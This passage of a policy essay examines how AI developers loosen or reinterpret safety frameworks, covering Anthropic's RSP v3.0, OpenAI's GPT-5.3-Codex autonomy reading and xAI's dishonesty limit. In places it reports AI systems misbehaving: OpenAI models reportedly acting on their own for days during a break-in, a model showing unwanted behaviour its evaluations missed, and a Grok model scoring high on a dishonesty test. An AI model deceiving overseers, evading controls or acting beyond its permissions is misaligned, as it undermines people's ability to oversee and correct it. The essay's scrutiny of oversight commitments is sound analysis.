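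The objection about speed is harder to answer. FASB spent about ten years on its current rules for leases, while Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP in less than five months. A standards body that slow would leave developers following thresholds known to be wrong. FASB can move quickly, but in the best-known example it did so under political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress pressed it to give banks the looser rules they wanted for valuing assets that had few buyers. It voted to relax the rules three weeks later.

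## Do the published reasons justify the change?

The banks that wanted looser accounting rules in 2009 had support in Congress, but they also argued that when hardly anyone is buying an asset, its market price no longer shows what it is worth. If they were right, the old rule measured value badly and deserved to change, regardless of who gained. So even a reader who knows when a developer changed a threshold, in which direction and with whose approval should look at the reasons the developer gave.

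Developers give three kinds of reason:

- **New evidence about the danger:** the developer has learned that a capability is more or less harmful than it assumed. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in 2024, when it demoted autonomous replication to a checkpoint.
- **New evidence about measurement:** the developer has learned that its tests don't show what it thought they did, or it has found better ones. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for this reason.
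- **The cost of complying while rivals do not:** the developer may still believe that everyone would be safer if every company followed the old rule, but it doesn't want to follow the rule alone.

Evidence about the danger or about measurement can show that a threshold was in the wrong place, so a revision based on it can be strictly a recalibration. Competition can't show this, but it may still be a good reason to change a policy, since a rule that makes sense for a whole industry can do harm when only one company keeps it. If the developer would be content to return to the old rule once every rival adopted it, competition was the real reason for the change.

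### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its RSP, published in February 2026, Anthropic ended its promise to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It divided the policy into plans it would carry out regardless of what other companies did and recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic described three problems with the old policy. The first was that test results had left the company in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

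The second problem was that governments had moved slowly, and federal policy in the United States had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

In the policy, Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place and others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan denied that the company was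 making a U-turn. He said that if its competitors were all transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the fullest case for it. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a disinterested source. He thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea. He wants policies that remove as much risk as possible for a given commercial cost, because he fears that costly rules with little benefit will cause a backlash and discredit the approach.

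Karnofsky believes a policy works best when its goals are hard but achievable. The old RSP set such a goal for resisting jailbreaks, and he doubts Anthropic would have got as far without it. But staff generally took the next set of standards to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except pausing, perhaps for years, or tightening security so much that it had a similar effect. He added that this prospect put pressure on staff to declare models safe.

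### Sorting Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic did not argue that the danger was smaller than it had thought. For models that could dramatically speed up research, its recommendations to the industry still call for a strong argument that they won't cause a catastrophe, and probably for security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic apparently still wants something like the old rule, provided everyone has to follow it.

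The measurement problem is real, but it supports less of the change than it seems to. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway and reported that they had proved feasible. So Anthropic could follow the old policy even when results were ambiguous. But it couldn't use ambiguous results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky made the same point when he said it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince the world.

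Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the failure of measurement as a warning. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Painter, who had reviewed an early draft of the policy, told *TIME* that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind capabilities. He liked the emphasis on publishing risks and plans, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm, as crossing a threshold was supposed to do under the old policy.

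The argument from impossibility also depends on competition. Under the old RSP, Anthropic was already supposed to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, until they were. A pause of several years would be expensive for any company, but it would cause the harm to safety that Anthropic described only if its rivals kept going.

Competition is therefore the main reason for the change, and according to Karnofsky, Anthropic expected to reach thresholds whose consequences it wanted to avoid. That is close to the definition of goalpost shifting. But he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, three months before any model triggered ASL-3, and he objected to unilateral commitments in principle. He would probably have wanted the change even if the models had improved more slowly, though the company might have taken longer to agree.

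### Would one company's pause help?

Whether Anthropic's reason is good depends on what would happen if it paused alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if every leading company carries on and 5% if they all pause. If only Anthropic pauses, less careful companies take the lead and the chance rises to 11%. Pausing alone would then make the world slightly more dangerous, even though a pause by all the companies would make it safer.

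But a lone pause might also persuade the others, or a government, to act. If *q* is the chance of that, Anthropic's pause reduces the risk when

5*q* + 11(1 − *q*) < 10

which means that *q* has to be above one in six, or about 17%. The argument for version 3.0 is sound if the real chance is lower than the break-even point, and fails if it is higher.

Karnofsky thinks the chance is low in the present political climate. He expects a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thinks a call for a slowdown is more credible from a company at the front of the race. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were more hopeful. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that could have spurred collective action. None of the three had much evidence, since no leading developer had ever tried a long pause.

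Anthropic can influence *q*. One critic, I.M.J. McInnis, complained that the company treated political will as a fact about the world when its chief executive had spent years playing down the possibility of a pause. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pressing harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short of that.

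Four questions help to test a stated reason, whichever kind it is.

### Does the reason address the clause that changed?

A developer's good reason for one change may not justify the others published with it. Competition explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and turned the most demanding security standards into recommendations. It doesn't explain everything in the revision, where Zhu found 27 unannounced changes.

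Anthropic, for instance, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation and guessed that the company no longer thought these weapons likely to cause a catastrophe. If they were right, the reason concerned the danger itself, and Anthropic could have published its evidence.

Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. It only recommends that the industry produce a similar document, at a higher threshold. Writing a document is far less of a burden than pausing, and a company can do it whether or not its rivals do. Anthropic may have thought that its new Risk Reports would make the affirmative case redundant, but that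 reason has nothing to do with competition.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for another change, its decision to stop specifying safeguards for models two levels ahead. It had found lists of future controls "overly rigid", and Karnofsky explained that nobody yet understands the more advanced risks well enough to say which controls would contain them. This reason addresses the clause that changed, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

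Williams and Freund listed some easy-to-keep promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as setting a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve any release above a certain capability. Competition can justify dropping the parts of a policy that it makes too burdensome, but a developer that gives this reason should be willing to bind itself to promises that are easy to keep.

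### Was the change foreseen in the earlier text?

If a policy sets out when its authors may loosen it, and those conditions are met, then loosening it complies with the policy. People still disagree about whether Anthropic had reserved the right to make the changes it made in version 3.0 of its policy.

Anthropic's defenders can point to the 2023 emergency exception and the 2024 footnote, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund concluded from the footnote that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle. Karnofsky noted that METR had recommended escape clauses of this kind from the beginning. But METR also said that a company using its escape clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

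Mowshowitz replied that the footnote was for emergencies caused by another developer, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. Williams and Freund described the same shift, saying that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

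Anthropic's text supports Mowshowitz on this point. In version 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for the conditions in the footnote and did not say that they had been met.

That leaves the general right to amend the policy, which Anthropic had reserved since the first version. That right permitted the revision, but it is little help in judging the reasons because it would have permitted any other revision too.

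Much of the anger is about what Anthropic's staff had told people. In 2023, a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the company's commitment to pause, and called the complaint lazy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that he had been describing the conditions at the time and had never claimed that they wouldn't change. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he thought had been consistent.

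Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the first version and many staff statements had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. But he also thought the early versions were full of ambiguities, and that nobody had settled what "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

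Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, asked whether people had acted on the promise. He believed that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some role in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped that lawmakers would copy the commitments once companies had shown that they worked. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of the promise.

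The dates make the complaint stronger. Thomas recalled that early discussions of something like version 3.0 were open to Anthropic's staff in January 2025. That spring, the company published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which still contained the old commitment. So anyone who relied on the promise for most of 2025 did so while Anthropic was considering a replacement it had not mentioned publicly.

These critics argue that a company should lose some trust when it takes back a promise that it benefited from and couldn't keep. Few of them say that Anthropic should have kept its word regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the change before it had to break the rule, but he wants it to say that it "intends" to do things rather than that it has "committed" to them. Good reasons for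 the revision don't answer the critics' argument, because they also suggest that the company should never have made the promise.

### What evidence would restore the old rule?

A developer that changes a rule because of a fact about the world should be able to say what it will do if that fact changes. Anthropic partly did this in an appendix to version 3.0, which describes three situations. Two involve a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that meets Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress.

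| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
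| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These conditions fit the reason Anthropic gave, because much of the old rule comes back if competition stops being an obstacle. But the evidence needed to show that they have been met would be hard to get. Anthropic would need to know how well every serious competitor had protected its unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. A single secretive company could keep the second condition from ever being met. When the evidence is unclear, these promises don't require a delay, which is the reverse of how Anthropic treated doubt about Opus 4.

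Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both small. He has also written a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and has said he might adapt it for publication. A public version would be a better answer to this question than anything in the policy, even if it weren't binding.

Anthropic attached no such condition to the measurement problem. It did not say that it would return to fixed thresholds if the science of testing improved, or how good the tests would have to be.

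### What does the developer offer in exchange?

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must admit when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. If it argues that a model adds little because the risk across the industry is already high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

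The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving safeguards. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development at the company and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. Another is to get better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will report on whether it reaches them and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because the company can't reach it.

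Williams and Freund thought these additions were valuable. No other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it softened as they studied the details. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they preferred. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they didn't think that much had been lost.

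Still, under Anthropic's old policy, a bad enough result was supposed to stop training. The new policy instead requires a report, in which the company may explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much outcry as a broken promise to pause. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Karnofsky acknowledged that little in the policy's text ensures that the reports will be any good. He is relying on committed staff and pressure from readers.

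Past experience gives some support to both sides on whether public goals can replace binding ones. Anthropic built strong defenses against jailbreaks when its policy required them for launching new models. Mowshowitz argues that fear of public anger enforced the old commitments, and that a missed aspiration won't cause the same anger. Karnofsky answers that the requirement worked because the goal was within reach, and that later goals were too remote to motivate anyone. But if that is right, making the Roadmap non-binding is odd. Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals to be achievable, so it could have committed itself to at least a few of them without much risk of having to pause for years.

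### What the law requires

Some developers must now give reasons when they change their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. If one of these companies makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice sets a similar duty for companies that sign it.

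| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | The modified framework and a justification | A changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, which gets an unredacted copy of the updated framework |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
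| Who must approve the change | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |

SB 53 does not define a material modification or say what a justification has to contain. A developer doesn't have to list the commitments it weakened or publish its evidence, and it can give its reasons a month after the new rule takes effect. Saying that rivals would not follow would satisfy the law as well as citing a laboratory trial would. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented new evidence could be violating it, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered, and only the attorney general can sue.

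It is also unclear which documents the duty covers. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and meets its legal obligations through the separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It published its reasons for version 3.0 of the RSP on the same day as the policy, so the question made no practical difference then. But a developer could weaken its best-known policy, leave its legal framework unchanged and argue that it owed the public no explanation. Someone could answer that the duty covers the RSP too, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The law also penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in the documents it covers.

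The Code of Practice requires more explanation, since a changelog has to say how the text changed as well as why. The changelog goes to officials who can ask questions, but the public may see less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code also allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, whatever their competitors are doing. Anthropic has signed the code, so in Europe it still has something like a unilateral duty to stop. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can change them in a revision.

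By late 2026, these laws had led to more argument about companies' behavior than about their reasons for revisions. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state sued under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and asked for penalties of $2,500 per violation.

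*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI made that request in August, after opposing the original bill. New York and Illinois have also passed laws covering safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed the level of detail that a framework needs among the choices California faces in putting its law into practice. The state could ask for the same detail in justifications. If each justification had to list the commitments the developer weakened, with the reason and evidence for each, a reader could check them against the old text in an afternoon.

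## Moving a threshold by reinterpreting it

Checking a justification against the old text only works if the developer has changed the text. A developer can also change what the text requires without editing it. It can decide that a rule doesn't cover a certain model, that a safeguard has a precondition, that a different test counts, or that it needs more proof before it treats a threshold as crossed. A redline wouldn't show any of these changes, and Zhu's method would usually miss them too, because Zhu left out system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside individual models.

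In its framework, for example, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on it all along. Even if Gallagher is wrong, the spokesperson's first answer didn't address the promise, which depends on how much performance has improved, not on which model Deep Think runs on.

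### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main tests, which covered hacking competitions, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI didn't think these tests could prove that a model was High, but it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was.

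Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for security controls and protections against misuse. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, in case the model deceives staff or evades their controls. OpenAI had been monitoring its coding models' internal use for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which is supposed to show that its protections are good enough.

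OpenAI said it didn't need those safeguards yet. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

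In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

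### Was the framework ambiguous?

The framework gives OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the entry for High cyber capability, though in the column that describes the risks, not the one that lists the safeguards. OpenAI calls those safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk it ties to autonomy is that a model will bypass the company's controls. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a possible response when an autonomous model is High in any category, which would add nothing for cybersecurity if a High rating were enough by itself.

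An outsider had also noticed the problem long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that long-range autonomy might also be needed, but that "it's not clear". The commentary is scathing about OpenAI in general, so it was not written to give the company an excuse.

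But the safeguards column contains no such condition. The framework also lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, one of which is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If only autonomous models needed these protections, OpenAI could hardly ever use that argument. The list makes more sense if every model rated High in cybersecurity needs a report, where OpenAI can try to show that the model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous.

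Autonomy matters on either reading, but the burden of proof differs. The stricter reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading lets it go ahead unless someone has shown that the model has it.

OpenAI had little evidence either way. It acknowledged having no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. In the same system card, it reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours and still get new results after 50 million tokens. That falls short of the framework's definition, which involves an entire attack without human direction, but it doesn't settle whether the model could meet that definition.

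Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the text was unambiguous, and that OpenAI had broken its framework even if the text was ambiguous. If the company couldn't rule out High autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it. OpenAI had followed this rule for hacking ability, but it treated doubt about autonomy as a reason to proceed. That inconsistency is harder to defend than OpenAI's reading of the table.

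OpenAI took the same position on its next general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, this time with slightly better evidence. It had observed models like GPT-5.3-Codex in use inside the company and found that they had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal.

By July, OpenAI was describing an internal model designed to work autonomously "for very long periods of time". It paused access to the model and strengthened the safeguards after the model showed unwanted behavior that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. That month it also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what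 it learned.

If a safeguard depends on a condition the developer can't measure well, the developer may not notice when that condition has been met. These later models illustrate the danger, though they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February.

The break-in started another argument about wording. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached the Critical level. But he admitted that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than the ones the models had exploited, such as one giving control of an operating system's core. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan how it read the phrase. A few weeks later, facing a similar doubt about Astra, it took the stricter option and applied some of its Critical safeguards before it was sure that the model qualified.

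### xAI's 50% limit

xAI (2025) set its limit on dishonesty in its framework of August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the rule, under which xAI would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The rule refers to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. The introduction does say that xAI "may utilize" its quantitative thresholds, and the December version (xAI, 2025) keeps that phrase. But if "may" made the limit optional, it did so for every model, and xAI wouldn't have needed a special argument about coding.

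The exemption has some justification. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so a bad score may be weak evidence that a coding model is dangerous. But the same applies to xAI's chatbots, so this is a reason to replace the test rather than excuse the model that failed it. Gallagher also points out that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

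xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of dishonesty.) The model met the limit, though only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied half the time would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time by luck alone. A developer that ran the test on several versions and released the best would have an even better chance of passing. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but its published rule didn't prevent it.

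In practice, the limit loosened in August 2025, when it failed to stop the first model known to exceed it. xAI didn't replace the number with its "margin of security" until June 2026, so someone who compared only the texts would date the loosening ten months too late.

### The pressure to find that a model is below the line

Holden Karnofsky has said that when applying a strict threshold from inside Anthropic, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He thought a pause forced by one of the company's next thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public.

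Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there. He had a reason to emphasize that pressure, because he was arguing for the policy that removed it, and outsiders can't check whether he is right about the decisions. Still, people rarely volunteer that their employer had a strong incentive to reach a convenient conclusion.

The pressure depends on how hard the triggered requirements would be to meet. Anthropic had already built the stricter safeguards when it applied them to Claude Opus 4, though it was unsure whether the model needed them. The GPT-5.3-Codex case looks similar. OpenAI had its misuse protections ready and resolved its doubt about hacking strictly, but its misalignment safeguards weren't ready and it resolved its doubt about autonomy leniently. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that readers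 should look hardest at interpretations that exempt a developer from safeguards it doesn't have ready.

People can also disagree about a text without any such motive. Karnofsky recalled that some Anthropic staff thought the company's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to model weights, while others thought the same text set a much lower bar. He considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available and thought the company probably met the looser one without some of its most ambitious new controls.

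### Why an open revision can be more honest

OpenAI could have added "with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column in January and published its reasons. Johnston himself described SB 53 as letting companies change their safety plans "as needed" as long as they don't violate or lie about them. Critics would have called the amendment a weakening, but they would have debated whether it was wise instead of debating, as they did, what OpenAI had originally promised.

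An amendment also binds the developer later. If OpenAI had written the condition into the text, everyone would have known that the safeguards were due once a model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to say how it would decide whether a model had it. A company that calls its new reading a clarification can also argue that it doesn't owe the justification SB 53 requires for a modification.

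Critics who punish developers for every visible loosening of a threshold may therefore encourage them to write vague thresholds, or to keep strict ones and interpret them loosely.

Deleting a strict rule has a downside, however. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation only because the old wording was still in place, and a regulator might yet enforce it. OpenAI also disclosed how it interpreted the rule and that its monitoring was weak, when it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz, who thought the company had broken the law, acknowledged that critics were punishing it for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. Changing the text doesn't make a revision honest, either. xAI removed the number from its June 2026 version without noting the change there.

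### Applying the four tests to an interpretation

The tests for revisions need only small changes to apply to reinterpretations. The test of reasons becomes mainly a test of fit, because a developer that says it is interpreting a rule has to show that the rule can be read that way.

| Test | Question | OpenAI's autonomy condition | xAI's coding exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the developer publish the reading before it tested the model? | No, it appeared in the model's own system card | No such exception in the rule published a week before the release |
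| Direction | Does the reading require less of this model than the plainest one would? | Yes, no misalignment safeguards | Yes, release despite a failing score |
| Approval | Who adopted it, and could anyone independent refuse? | Not stated, and no outsider could refuse | Not stated |
| Fit | Would a careful reader with no stake have found this meaning in the text? | Possibly, and one did in 2025 | Unlikely |

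Both companies could have spoken up earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported on 10 December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, so OpenAI had eight weeks to clarify what that rating would require. xAI had presumably built its coding model by the time it published the limit, and could have included an exception.

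Readers learn the most from the direction of an interpretation when they compare it with others by the same developer. A developer that always resolves doubt in its own favor deserves less trust than one that sometimes accepts an interpretation that goes against its interests, as OpenAI did with Astra.

An interpretation usually gets weaker approval than a revision. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but doesn't name anyone to decide what the safeguards require. The group confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI didn't say whether the group had also approved the interpretation that made autonomy decisive. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release.

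A reader can judge whether a new interpretation fits the text by comparing it with commentary from before the dispute and checking whether it leaves any other passage without a purpose. OpenAI's interpretation does reasonably well on the first check and badly on the second. A reader can also check whether the developer writes its interpretation into the next version of the document, so that everyone can hold it to the new wording. OpenAI promised in February to do this. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing that version.

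## How AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and other trackers judged revisions

Few people have time to read a dozen safety frameworks closely, let alone the system cards in which developers explain how they interpret them. Many rely instead on trackers, outsiders who record and rate what AI developers promise and do about safety. Three trackers have rated the leading developers and also judged particular revisions.

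Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, ran AI Lab Watch alone. He rated what companies did to reduce extreme risks and commented on new versions of their frameworks. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates what companies promise in writing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their practices and promises.

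All three mainly judge a revision by its direction, meaning whether the new version is stricter or looser than the old one. Stein-Perlman also considered approval, and SaferAI looks at whether a company explained its changes. None of them checks timing systematically, though a footnote in SaferAI's main study gives one striking example.

### Two verdicts on Anthropic's 2024 rewrite

In October 2024, SaferAI judged version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP a step backwards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions of what it wanted to detect and achieve. Anthropic would decide later how to show that a model fell short of a threshold, and Papadatos thought this would make it easy to shift the goalposts as models improved. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

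Stein-Perlman was milder in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He accepted that it is hard to choose exact safeguards in advance, and he liked that Anthropic had published its non-binding plans for ASL-3. He also found places where the policy had become weaker. For example, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since its last full assessment, but it didn't say how often. If it checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months and not notice that an assessment was due until seven and a half.

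In the discussion below the post, one reply took SaferAI's complaint apart and found it half right:

| Part of the policy | Was version 2.0 weaker? |
|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Yes, the threshold was much higher |
| Threshold for weapons | Not really, though it might now leave out moderately sophisticated groups |
| ASL-3 rules for releasing a model | Yes, though the changes did not feel huge |
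| ASL-3 security | No, but both versions were quite vague |

The two trackers differed mostly over how much to value precision. SaferAI gives credit for commitments that outsiders can check, so a company that replaces a number with a judgment will nearly always lose marks. Stein-Perlman cared more about whether the policy would lead the company to act sensibly. At first he too regretted that Anthropic had dropped specific security measures, but during the discussion he decided that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, and that promising to adopt particular ones would therefore waste effort.

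He added that general promises need strong outside auditing, which Anthropic had not offered. An Anthropic employee answered that no third party could currently do such an audit, and pointed to METR's own statements about its limits. Someone from METR replied that this conclusion would be misleading because, although METR was short of staff, the bigger obstacle was how much access and information the companies were willing to share.

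Stein-Perlman also made an accusation that he later withdrew. Anthropic's 2023 policy put the ASL-3 threshold at a 50% success rate on autonomy tasks. In a later report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic described 50% on its five tasks as a "yellow line", a warning point that a model should reach before the threshold. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had misdescribed its own threshold, and wrote that he would have called this a lie if its staff had not seemed genuinely confused. Another reader then reread the text and concluded that the threshold applied to a wider class of tasks, of which the five were only examples. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman apologized and corrected the claim wherever he had made it.

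The same reader thought the five tasks made a poor warning. A model right at the threshold can pass exactly half of all the tasks in the class. Given five of them at random, it has only a 50% chance of passing three or more, so the warning would fail half the time. Anthropic may have hoped that its lenient pass mark for each task would make up for this.

Even Stein-Perlman, who knew these policies better than almost anyone outside the companies, misjudged whether a threshold had moved. A tracker's verdict is therefore useful for finding the passages to read, but not as a substitute for reading them.

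### OpenAI's rewrite and the promises it had ignored

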